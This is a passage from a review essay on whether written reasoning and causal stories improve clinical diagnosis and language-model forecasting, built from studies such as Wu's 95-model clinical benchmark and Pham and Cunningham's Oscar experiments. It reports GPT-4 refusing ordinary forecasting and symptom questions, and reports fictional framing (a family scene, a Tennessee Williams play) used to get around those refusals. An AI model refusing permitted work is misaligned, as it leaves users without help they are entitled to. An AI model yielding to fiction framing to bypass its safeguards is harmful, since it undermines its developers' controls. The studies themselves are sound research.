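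Teaching the reflection procedure itself has produced weaker results. Students who learned it in *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024) remembered more findings relevant to the alternative diagnosis, which suggests they had considered that diagnosis more carefully. But the trainees in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* were no more accurate on later cases after learning the method.

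### Explaining a case in order to learn

Martine Chamberland and others have studied self-explanation, in which students working on a case explain to themselves how the underlying disease produces the symptoms. This is closer to a causal story than deliberate reflection is. In an experiment they published in 2011, students who had explained cases this way did better a week later than students who had worked on the same cases without doing so, but only on diseases that were less familiar to them.

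Self-explanation therefore seems to help people learn from one patient and diagnose the next, which is different from making the explained diagnosis more accurate. A busy clinic that demands an explanation for every decision may get the first benefit without the second. In *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning*, Varpio, Bergeron, Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues consider the evidence for both methods good enough that medical schools may want to adopt them. However, *Teaching and learning clinical reasoning skill in undergraduate medical students* (2024) reviewed 54 studies of how to teach clinical reasoning and found that many had not properly accounted for other possible causes of the improvement.

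Students who explain their diagnoses well also tend to get them right. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) analysed 12,400 computer-simulated cases that 1,066 medical students completed. The students misdiagnosed about one in five. Their scores for justifying the diagnosis averaged 3.5 when they were right and 2.4 when they were wrong. They also spent 45% more time on the patient's history in the cases they got right, so careful reading may have improved both the diagnosis and the justification. The scores may also differ because it is hard to write a good justification for a wrong diagnosis.

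### Written reasoning by 95 language models

Researchers can ask a language model for the same judgment with and without written reasons and compare the answers. Wu, Xie and colleagues did this in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), testing 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, published case reports and online consultations. The researchers used one prompt that requested only the answer and another that told the model to work step by step before answering.

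Most of the tasks test how well a model reads. A model might have to find every drug and dose in a note, assign the right code to a condition, answer a question about a record or summarise it. Some tasks require a diagnosis, and at least one requires predicting whether a patient will die in hospital. The results therefore bear mainly on whether written reasoning helps a model extract what is already in a record, and only slightly on prediction.

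Written reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, fell from 44.8 to 43.3 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7. The largest gain was 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four more pairs of prompts on four models, and the scores fell every time.

Some of this loss may have little to do with clinical judgment. Many tasks require an exact output format, and some models often failed to give a valid response when they had to reason first. Wu and colleagues scored summaries and answers to questions by how many words and phrases they shared with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words could lose points.

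Wu and colleagues report that weaker models lost the most. When they sorted the models into five groups by their scores without reasoning, the strongest group lost 5.8% of its score on average and the weakest lost 9.9%. The weakest group's loss would have been about 8% without BioMistral-7B, a small medical model that lost 47%. The pattern also depends on measuring losses as percentages. In points, the strongest group lost more, about 2.4 compared with less than 2 for the weakest, because the weakest models started with lower scores.

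Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before replying. Wu and colleagues tested both modes with both prompts and report the results in their full table of scores.

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off, answer only | Thinking off, written reasoning | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
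| 14B | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

With the answer-only prompt, turning on thinking mode improved each of these models' scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Four other Qwen3 models in the study also improved. So reasoning before the answer helped when it took the form the developer had trained the model to use. Asking for a step-by-step account in the reply worsened the scores of the models in the table, whether thinking mode was on or off.

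The headline figure therefore means something different for models that already reason before they reply. The answer-only prompt doesn't remove their reasoning, and the step-by-step prompt adds a second round that the reader can see, so the loss for these models comes from adding a visible explanation. All 95 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most current models reason before they reply, so the columns with thinking on are probably the better guide to what a hospital would see now.

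Asking for reasoning tended to lower scores more when the reasoning was longer. For four models, Wu and colleagues divided the cases in each task into ten groups by the length of the reasoning, then compared the reasoning prompt with the answer-only prompt on the same cases. GPT-4o lost roughly 5% on the cases with the shortest reasoning and 15% on those with the longest. For Me-LLaMA, a model trained on medical texts, the loss grew from about 5% to 22%. The cases with longer reasoning were often harder, since scores with the answer-only prompt also fell on them, but those scores fell much less.

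The losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the record. A program picked out the medical concepts in the record and in the reasoning, and Wu and colleagues calculated two measures:

overlap = concepts in both / concepts in either

coverage = concepts in both / concepts in the record

If a record mentions ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of which are in the record, the overlap is 6/12 and the coverage is 6/10. Reasoning that mentions many conditions missing from the patient's notes will have a low overlap, however plausible it sounds. Higher values of both measures went with better scores and smaller losses. Wu and colleagues did not experimentally vary the length or the overlap, so confusing cases may have caused both the rambling and the wrong answers, and telling a model to keep its reasoning short might not help.

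Wu and colleagues examined what went wrong in the reasoning on three harder tasks (predicting death in hospital and two kinds of diagnosis). They had OpenAI's o3 check the reasoning of four models for unsupported claims, omissions and unfinished arguments. o3 flagged unsupported or medically false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's texts and in 23% to 28% of the other models'. Me-LLaMA left out important facts in 88% of its texts, and the other three did so in 3% or fewer. A clinician who checked a sample of 200 confirmed nearly all of the errors o3 had flagged, though this doesn't show how many errors o3 had missed.

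Some models treated an illness from the patient's past as a current one. This mistake is easy to make in a causal story, because an old heart attack, mistaken for a current one, would explain today's chest pain very well. A doctor who knew the record would catch the mistake, but one who read only the model's explanation might not.

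## Prompt experiments on language models that forecast events

Most of the clinical tasks that Wu and colleagues used had an answer in the patient's record. Forecasting questions have no such record, so a causal story can do more to help or mislead the model. Several experiments have asked models the same questions about future events using different prompts, then scored the answers.

### Predicting the Oscars with a fictional family

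The most striking result in favour of stories comes from *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, by the economists Pham and Cunningham (2024). They later gave the paper a more cautious title, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, and added a repeat of the experiment.

In spring 2023, two research assistants questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, about the Academy Awards of March 2022. The models' training data ended in September 2021, so in principle it did not include the results. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an award and asked which was most likely to win, given the buzz around them and the pattern of earlier years. The narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the presenter read out the same nominees and then announce the winner. Each assistant entered each prompt 50 times, for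 100 answers per prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the real winner.

| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1 | 2 | 25 | 100 |
| Actor (Will Smith) | 17 | 80 | 19 | 97 |
| Supporting actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34 | 73 | 35 | 99 |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 42 |
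| Picture (*CODA*) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

GPT-4 predicted all five awards better when asked to tell a story. But the story prompt also made GPT-3.5 more consistent when it was wrong. In GPT-3.5's scenes, J. K. Simmons won supporting actor 83% of the time and Olivia Colman won best actress 69% of the time, though both lost. These percentages are shares of the model's answers, not probabilities that it stated. Neither model stated any, and someone who treated GPT-3.5's consistency as confidence would have bet heavily on Simmons.

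Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. Both models refused every direct request but supplied figures for a scene in which Jerome Powell, chair of the US central bank, looks back on the year in a speech. GPT-4's unemployment figures followed the real decline closely, but its inflation figures varied widely. For October 2021, the middle 90% ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. When another version of the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas, which should have suggested higher prices, GPT-4's inflation figures were lower and less accurate.

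### Refusals, leaks and the order of a list

GPT-4 often declined to answer the direct questions. For best actor, it made no prediction in 48 of its 100 answers and named several people in another 26. Of the remaining 26, which each named one actor, 19 (73%) named Smith. The 97% from the story prompt is still higher, but refusals and multiple answers account for most of the gap. They explain less of the gap for best actress, where GPT-4 declined 40 times and about 22% of the remaining answers named Chastain, compared with 42% of the scenes.

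Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had discouraged its models from making predictions, and that asking for fiction got around this. In another example, they told GPT-4 about a headache and blood in the urine, and it declined to offer a diagnosis. When they asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play about a patient with the same symptoms, the doctor in the scene suggested an infection, kidney stones or cancer.

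They repeated the experiment in May 2024 with updated models. GPT-4's training data now extended to December 2023, so it included the winners. GPT-3.5's ended in January 2022, two months before the ceremony.

| Award | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Actress | 52 | 53 | 93 | 100 |
| Picture | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

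Pham and Cunningham conclude that the narrative prompt consistently did better than the direct one. But only GPT-3.5 had to predict these awards, and the story made almost no difference to its results. GPT-4 could recall the winners from its training data. Surprisingly, it still almost never named the best picture winner when prompted directly, perhaps because the words "most likely to win" led it to write as though the ceremony had yet to happen. This is evidence that a story can help a model retrieve a fact, which is a different skill from forecasting.

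The same result makes it harder to rule out a leak in 2023. If GPT-4's earlier training data had included a few texts about the ceremony, the model would probably have scored modestly on the direct questions and very high in the scenes, as it did for three of the acting awards. Pham and Cunningham checked for leaks by asking about basketball results, lottery numbers and the top-grossing films of early 2022, and both models failed with both prompts. GPT-4's poor record on best picture also counts against a complete leak. A partial leak remains possible, since far more people write about the Oscars than about lottery numbers.

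The perfect score for supporting actor may be due to the order of the nominees. The other four lists were alphabetical, but this one put Kotsur, the winner, first. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three later models chose the first option in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, against 37% expected by chance. Order can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 was given the same list and usually chose Simmons, who came fourth.

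Asking a model about one award 100 times measures how consistent its answers are, but gives little evidence of how often it would be right about other events. The Oscars experiment covered five awards from a single evening.

### A script whose experts are never wrong

Lu tested the idea on 464 questions, using a film script modelled on Pham and Cunningham's scenes. People often use fiction to get around a model's refusals, so Lu also wanted to know whether it produces good answers. Both prompts included the same news, in up to 30 short article summaries per question. For 334 questions, Lu collected the articles afterwards and filtered them by date. For the 130 held-out questions, Lu collected them on the day each question opened, so that no later edit could give away the answer.

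The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for the median of five answers.

| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, script | Held-out set, direct | Held-out set, script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
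| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

On the main set, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the script, and Qwen3-235B did slightly better. On the held-out set, 10 did worse and both Qwen models did better. The average loss was 0.040 on the main set and 0.030 on the held-out set. The overall direction is fairly clear, but the smallest differences could easily be due to chance, and the 12 results are not independent because all the models answered the same questions.

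The cause is less clear, because the two prompts differed in much more than fiction. The direct prompt included instructions to start from base rates, give the strongest arguments on both sides, break hard problems into parts and look for "clashing causal forces". The script prompt had none of these instructions, its word limit left little room for reasoning, and it didn't require the characters to explain why anything had happened. The direct prompt therefore called for more causal reasoning than the script did, so Lu's result is evidence against forecasting with one kind of fiction and has little bearing on causal explanation.

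Lu also added a rule to the script that the experts were never wrong, because models otherwise sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts admitted a mistake. But a well-calibrated model should write some scenes like that. If the experts had said 70%, they should turn out to be wrong three times in ten.

The rule could lower accuracy even if the model had the same information about the event. Suppose that information supports a forecast of 80%. On average, in four scripts out of five, the model writes that the event happened and that the experts had said 90%, and in the other it writes that the event did not happen and that they had said 10%. The average forecast is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If 80% is the right figure, the average of five such scripts has an expected Brier score about 0.024 worse than a plain forecast of 80%. About 0.020 of this comes from variation between the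 scripts, and the rest from the bias towards 50%.

In this example, each script looks too confident, but their average is not confident enough. Something similar may explain part of the two Claude models' underconfidence with the script, but mixing scripts like these would never bring a forecast of 80% down to the 50% that the models gave.

### Thirty-eight ways of asking

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared a control prompt, which asked for a probability in a fixed format, with 37 variants that each added or reworded one instruction. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions that closed in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The models received no news articles.

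The table shows the forecasts' average distance from 50%, in percentage points, and the estimated change in Brier score compared with the control. A negative change is an improvement.

| Prompt | What it added | Distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 13.4 | |
| Frequency | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | Start from how often similar events have happened, then adjust | 15.9 | −0.011 |
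| Chain of thought | Explain the reasoning step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Premortem | Describe what led to the event, then what prevented it | 15.4 | −0.008 |
| Scenarios | Imagine scenarios in which the event does or does not occur | 14.7 | −0.007 |
| Counterfactual | Consider what would follow if some past outcome had been different | 16.2 | −0.004 |
| Bayesian | Start from a prior probability and update it on each piece of information | 19.9 | +0.030 |
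| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers, assess them and choose the best | 17.5 | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful results at the bottom were statistically significant. With 37 comparisons, about two would pass the usual test by chance, so Schoenegger and colleagues applied a stricter one. They appear to have made the correction twice, but the results for the frequency and base-rate prompts are not significant even if it is made once. In a simpler test, those two prompts did significantly better, as did one that asked the model to begin with a general principle. But that test treated four models' answers to the same question as independent evidence, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

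Step-by-step reasoning moved the forecasts further from 50%, from 13.4 to 17.2 points away. If every forecast had moved by this amount, from 63.4% to 67.2% for the favoured outcome, the score would have improved only if that outcome happened more than 65.3% of the time, which is the midpoint of the two forecasts. The estimate suggests that the more extreme forecasts did no harm and may have helped a little. The plausible range for the change in score is about −0.02 to zero, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning was useless.

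The premortem is the closest of these prompts to a request for a causal story. The model had to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely occurred, describe the "chain of events and factors" behind it, and then do the same for the opposite outcome. Unlike the scenario exercise for Tetlock's experts, the premortem prompt shows no sign of doing harm. Telling both stories may have kept either from dominating, much as a second explanation did for Hirt and Markman's participants. The results in the table can't test this, because no prompt asks for a story about one outcome alone.

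Another prompt had two characters, Alex and Morgan, debate the question from opposite sides. The estimated loss was 0.009, which could be due to chance. That is much smaller than the average loss from Lu's script, though the questions and models were different. Fictional framing may hurt predictions less when the characters can disagree.

The Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, even though good forecasters are supposed to update from a base rate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of the calculation without being able to carry it out. The lack of news probably made this worse, because a model with nothing new to read has to update on facts from memory and may count some that are already reflected in its base rate. Each update then makes the forecast more extreme. The Bayesian forecasts were the most extreme of all 38 sets.

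The propose-evaluate-select prompt has a different weakness. It told the model to choose one of its five answers instead of averaging them. A similar prompt, which asked for three lines of reasoning and the answer most consistent with all three, also scored slightly worse than the control.

Warnings about bias had no visible effect. Telling the models to be cautious of overconfidence changed the score by 0.000 and left the forecasts about as far from 50% as before. Huang and colleagues report that debiasing instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on judgment tasks involving base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and attachment to the status quo, although the instructions greatly reduced the preference for the first option in a list. Lord and colleagues had found that telling people to be unbiased did little to help them.

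### Combining the prompts

In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts and added others from published research and automatic prompt-writing tools. They also added two models, o1 and o1-mini, that reason before replying. None of the 18 new prompts significantly improved accuracy.

The best estimate, −0.009, came from a prompt that combined base rates, pros and cons, the premortem, scenarios and frequencies. Combining base rates with step-by-step reasoning had no effect, even though each had seemed to help a little on its own. The test favored these combinations because the researchers had chosen the techniques using the same 100 questions. The combinations still did not convincingly beat the control, so the small gains in the first study may have been partly luck.

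One prompt from experienced human forecasters clearly hurt predictions, with a loss of 0.023. The model had to give the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each statement was true, and then settle on final odds.

This resembles the investor's table of paths without the column of probabilities, because the prompt didn't ask how likely the related statements were. A model could easily treat them as if they had all come true. If it mostly generated statements that favoured the event, its forecasts would be too high. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, while the six models' averages across all the prompts were no higher than about 45%. These figures are consistent with this explanation, but Schoenegger and colleagues don't test it.

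### Causal chains that a program adds up

A program can do the arithmetic that these prompts left to the model. In *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini read source texts and drew a network of people, organisations and other entities. Each link marks one thing as causing, enabling or preventing another, and has a strength between 0 and 1. The program looks for chains of links that end at the event in question.

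A chain's confidence is the product of the strengths of its links, adjusted for how old the evidence is and how many steps separate it from the event. Longer chains therefore tend to count for less, as the conjunction rule says they should. Chains that share too many links with a stronger one pointing the same way are dropped, so that the same story doesn't count twice. The program then combines the chains that favour "yes":

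Y = 1 − (1 − confidence of chain 1) × (1 − confidence of chain 2) × …

It calculates N in the same way from the chains that favour "no", and compares the two:

odds of "yes" = [(1 + Y) / (1 − Y)] ÷ [(1 + N) / (1 − N)]

Suppose two chains support "yes", with confidences of 0.4 and 0.3, and one supports "no", with 0.5. Then Y is 0.58, N is 0.5, and the odds of "yes" are 1.25, or a probability of 56%. Counting the first chain twice would raise Y to 0.75 and the probability to 70%. People can make the same mistake when they read one explanation in two newspapers and count it as two.

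The final forecast is a weighted average of this probability and the language model's own. The causal estimate gets more weight when there are many strong chains on both sides, and none when there are no chains. Liu and colleagues compared the method with a direct prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt, among others. The table gives average Brier scores for two groups of questions, the first from four general forecasting sets and the second from four further sets, including clinical trials and golf.

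| Model and questions | Direct | Chain of thought | CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, first group | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, first group | 0.254 | 0.228 | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3, first group | 0.244 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second group | 0.265 | 0.259 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, second group | 0.242 | 0.256 | 0.217 |

CHAIN had the best score in every row, though the direct prompt was a weak baseline, with scores close to those from answering 50% every time. Chain of thought improved all three models' scores by about 0.024 on the first group. On the second, it helped GPT-4o-mini slightly and made Gemini worse. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help with some kinds of question and not others, which may be why Schoenegger and colleagues found only a small average effect.

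CHAIN combines causal reasoning with dated events, past outcomes and contradictions from the source texts, and any of these could have contributed to its success. Liu and colleagues tested the method with DeepSeek-V3, changing one part at a time. On the first group, the average score worsened by 0.020 without the weighting of evidence by age and causal distance, by 0.013 without the step that combines the chains, and by 0.004 with a fixed weight in the final average. The full method had beaten the direct prompt by 0.065, so most of the gain remained after each change. Testing a version with the same evidence but no causal links would show how much the links add.

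Liu and colleagues also found that forecasts got worse when they fixed the weight on the causal estimate too high. The chains were useful as a correction to the model's own forecast.

### Rating a detailed scenario above one of its parts

A model that gives too much weight to stories might break the conjunction rule, as the students did with Linda the bank teller. The Linda problem is a poor test of this because the question and its correct answer appear in many textbooks, so a model might pass by reproducing a memorized answer and still make the error on a new question. Huang and colleagues note that other researchers have tried a range of tasks from cognitive psychology on GPT-3, but their own judgment tests do not cover the conjunction rule.

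Forecasting questions make a better test. A researcher could ask a model for the probability that the egg recall closes before October 1, then ask the same model in a separate conversation for the probability that the company traces the cartons, the official finds nothing new and the recall closes before October 1. The second probability should never be higher, because the recall closing by that date is only one of the three events it requires. A model with no memory of the first conversation can answer both questions without comparing them, whereas the analysts in Istanbul might have noticed how the two were related.

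Such a consistency check doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Suppose the model gives 20% to the closure and 30% to the detailed story. Replacing both with 25% lowers the sum of the two squared errors by at least 0.005 whatever happens, and by 0.105 if the recall closes by some other route. In general, if the story gets a probability *c* and the broader event a lower probability *a*, moving both to the midpoint saves at least

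(*c* − *a*)² / 2

The gain is small unless the gap is large, so the check is more useful as a warning that detail is driving the forecasts. Researchers can also test for this problem by asking about several rival outcomes in separate conversations and adding up the answers. This method revealed the inflated forecasts about Canada.

However, passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model forecasts well. A model that gives every event a 10% chance never breaks the conjunction rule, but its forecasts are worthless. Liu and colleagues list consistency checks among the methods that other researchers have used to improve forecasts, though making a model's answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

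### What carries over to newer models

None of these experiments included a model released in 2026. The two papers from that year used older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3. Some of the findings are more likely than others to hold for newer models.

Asking a model for a story probably no longer works better than asking it directly, at least where the advantage came from avoiding refusals. In 2023, GPT-4 declined to pick a best actor almost half the time. In Schoenegger and colleagues' first study, the models failed to give a forecast in under 3% of cases, and more than a third of those failures came from a prompt that invited them to abstain.

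A script like Lu's, which tells the model to write about experts who are always right, may well still hurt forecasts when models reason before they reply. OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro both reason this way, and the script worsened their scores on the main set by more than 0.06 each.

Telling a model to think step by step probably matters less now, since most current models do so anyway. Schoenegger and colleagues found much the same pattern when they added o1 and o1-mini, with no prompt giving a reliable gain. Asking for a base rate is still easy to try, but the evidence that it helps is weak, and a newer model may use one without being told.

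The experiment most similar to the studies of people would be easy to run on a current model. Researchers would give the model the same news in every prompt and randomly assign it to explain why an event will happen, why it won't, or both, before it gives a probability. In a fourth condition, the model would give a probability without telling a story. The difference between the first two conditions would show how far a one-sided story moves the forecast, and the Brier scores would show how much that hurts accuracy.

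## Tests that remove a language model's written reasoning or the evidence behind it

The reasons a model writes alongside a forecast may not have improved it, and they may not be what produced it. Either can be true without the other, since writing out reasons can improve a forecast even if they omit what mattered most, and an accurate account can describe reasoning that made no difference. Researchers measure what the reasoning adds by removing it and comparing accuracy and confidence. They test whether it produced the forecast by changing the evidence and checking whether the reasoning changes along with the forecast.

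### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words by a rule), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

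Their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, up to 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The written steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, and models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a solver program. This suggests that written reasoning has a fairly narrow use in forecasting. It may help a model multiply odds by a series of factors, as Cao and colleagues' models did, more than it helps a model judge whether a staff shortage will delay a recall.

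In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which reasoning hurts models' performance, choosing six on which psychologists had found that thinking in words makes people do worse. Reasoning clearly hurt models on three of them: recognising faces, judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, and learning categories with exceptions.

The category task came from Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, who had found that explaining made people apply a broad pattern even to its exceptions. A model sorted ten vehicles into two groups and was told after each answer whether it was right. One feature gave the correct group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. The model went through the list repeatedly until it made no mistakes or had completed 15 passes.

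| Model | Average passes, direct answers | Average passes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

When GPT-4o reasoned, it stopped improving at about eight out of ten, the score from following the general rule, even though the conversation already contained all the right answers. Reasoning no longer hurt its score when prompts firmly told it to match licence plates. The model could therefore do the task while reasoning, but by default reasoning led it to look for a rule. Asking for a causal story could have a similar effect on a model that has ten past recalls to learn from, although this experiment did not involve forecasts.

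On the other three tasks, models' results didn't match people's, partly because models don't share all of our limits. People choosing between four flats saw 48 statements for four seconds each, and did worse when they deliberated afterwards. Models could reread every statement, and reasoning mostly helped them. Explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true makes people worse at spotting the contradiction. On two of three sets of such statements, reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from just over 50% to about 94%, but lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

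Later work on models trained to reason before they reply has also had mixed results. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then peaks and falls. Some of the fall may occur because harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence, using questions about what other people believe or intend. Long reasoning was associated with failure there too, but limiting its length reduced the problem, so the length itself probably caused some of the harm.

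The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant in a social setting but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested tasks that depend on individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Thinking mode lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score in one comparison and barely changed Gemma4-31B's. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored above 99% on two of the tasks, but it always reasons, so its score doesn't show what reasoning added. In Wu and colleagues' clinical tests, built-in reasoning could help where an extra written account hurt.

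### Reasoning and overconfidence

Reasoning can also change how sure a model is of its answer. Most studies of this use the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

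If a model assigns 90% confidence to half of its answers and 70% of those are right, and assigns 60% confidence to the other half and 60% of those are right, its calibration error is 0.10.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can make models overconfident. In their account, a model settles on an idea early and each later sentence builds on it, so confidence grows even if the idea is wrong. This is the danger of following one path in the sum over reasoning texts. They tested it with 47 trick questions. In one, a frog climbs three metres up a ten-metre wall each day and slides back two each night, and the model has to say when it reaches the top. (It does so on day 8, though 10 is a tempting answer.)

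The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Average confidence here is the published accuracy plus the published gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Instruction | Right answers | Average confidence | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46% | 95% | 0.044 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 0.104 |
| Work step by step | 65% | 99% | 0.050 |
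| Try several approaches and check | 74% | 98% | 0.015 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49 points in the first row to 25 in the last, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3. The published calibration errors can't be right if they cover the same answers. Calibration error is the average size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. In the first row, it would have to be at least 0.49.

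The study tested the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only with the direct instruction, so it provides no evidence about longer reasoning in large models. Only 574 of 1,368 replies (42%) were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that an unsure model may be more likely to hedge or leave out a number, which would make the model look too confident in the remaining replies. The study gives little reason to think that longer reasoning causes overconfidence.

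Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that reasoning can help a model work through, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the calibration error by 5.5%. SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, which reasoning can't supply if the model never learned them. On that test, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error grew by much more.

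Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The models' reasoning may have made them more confident in these wrong answers in particular, but a model that became 7 points more confident about everything would show the same 7-point rise here, while its calibration would improve on questions it always got right. The SimpleQA result is more convincing because it includes both kinds of question.

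Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built from the same base models, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. Greater accuracy doesn't explain all of this advantage. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1's calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246).

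The ordinary models also reasoned step by step, so the comparison was between two kinds of reasoning. The reasoning models explored alternatives and backtracked more often. When Yoon and colleagues removed these parts from the text, calibration got worse. Asking a model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little. Similarly, Koriat and colleagues had found that people's calibration improved when they wrote down a reason against their answer.

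The two studies are compatible because Yoon and colleagues varied the kind of reasoning, while Mei and colleagues varied the amount. Learning to consider alternatives could improve calibration even if another thousand words of reasoning did not.

Considering alternatives doesn't guarantee a moderate forecast, though. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and models to rate how likely one everyday event was given another, for example that crops had perished after a drought. In 90 of the 100 reasoning texts the researchers read, the model considered other outcomes. Yet the models seldom gave ratings near the middle of the scale, where people often put theirs. On a sample of 30 items, raising the reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median rating. Kamath and colleagues contrast this result with the overconfidence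 that Mei and colleagues found, but the items Kamath and colleagues used have no right answers, so the result can't show whether calibration improved.

Studies closer to forecasting also disagree about whether more reasoning improves calibration. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), models predicted numbers by giving a range. More reasoning effort raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's ranges that contained the true value from about 65% to 73%, but it had little effect on GPT-5.1's. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), effort had no consistent effect. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value at most 44% of the time, and models that didn't reason were about as overconfident as those that did. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) attributes GPT-5.2's poor calibration on prediction-market questions to extended reasoning. However, it compares GPT-5.2 with other companies'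 models, so any difference between them could be the cause.

### Forcing an answer before the reasoning

If a model would give the same answer without reasoning, its reasons may be little more than a justification. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested this on forecasting models trained by Eternis, a company that employs some of the researchers. They ran the forced-answer test on a model with about 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the tests that changed the evidence on one with about 8 billion, so the results don't describe a single model.

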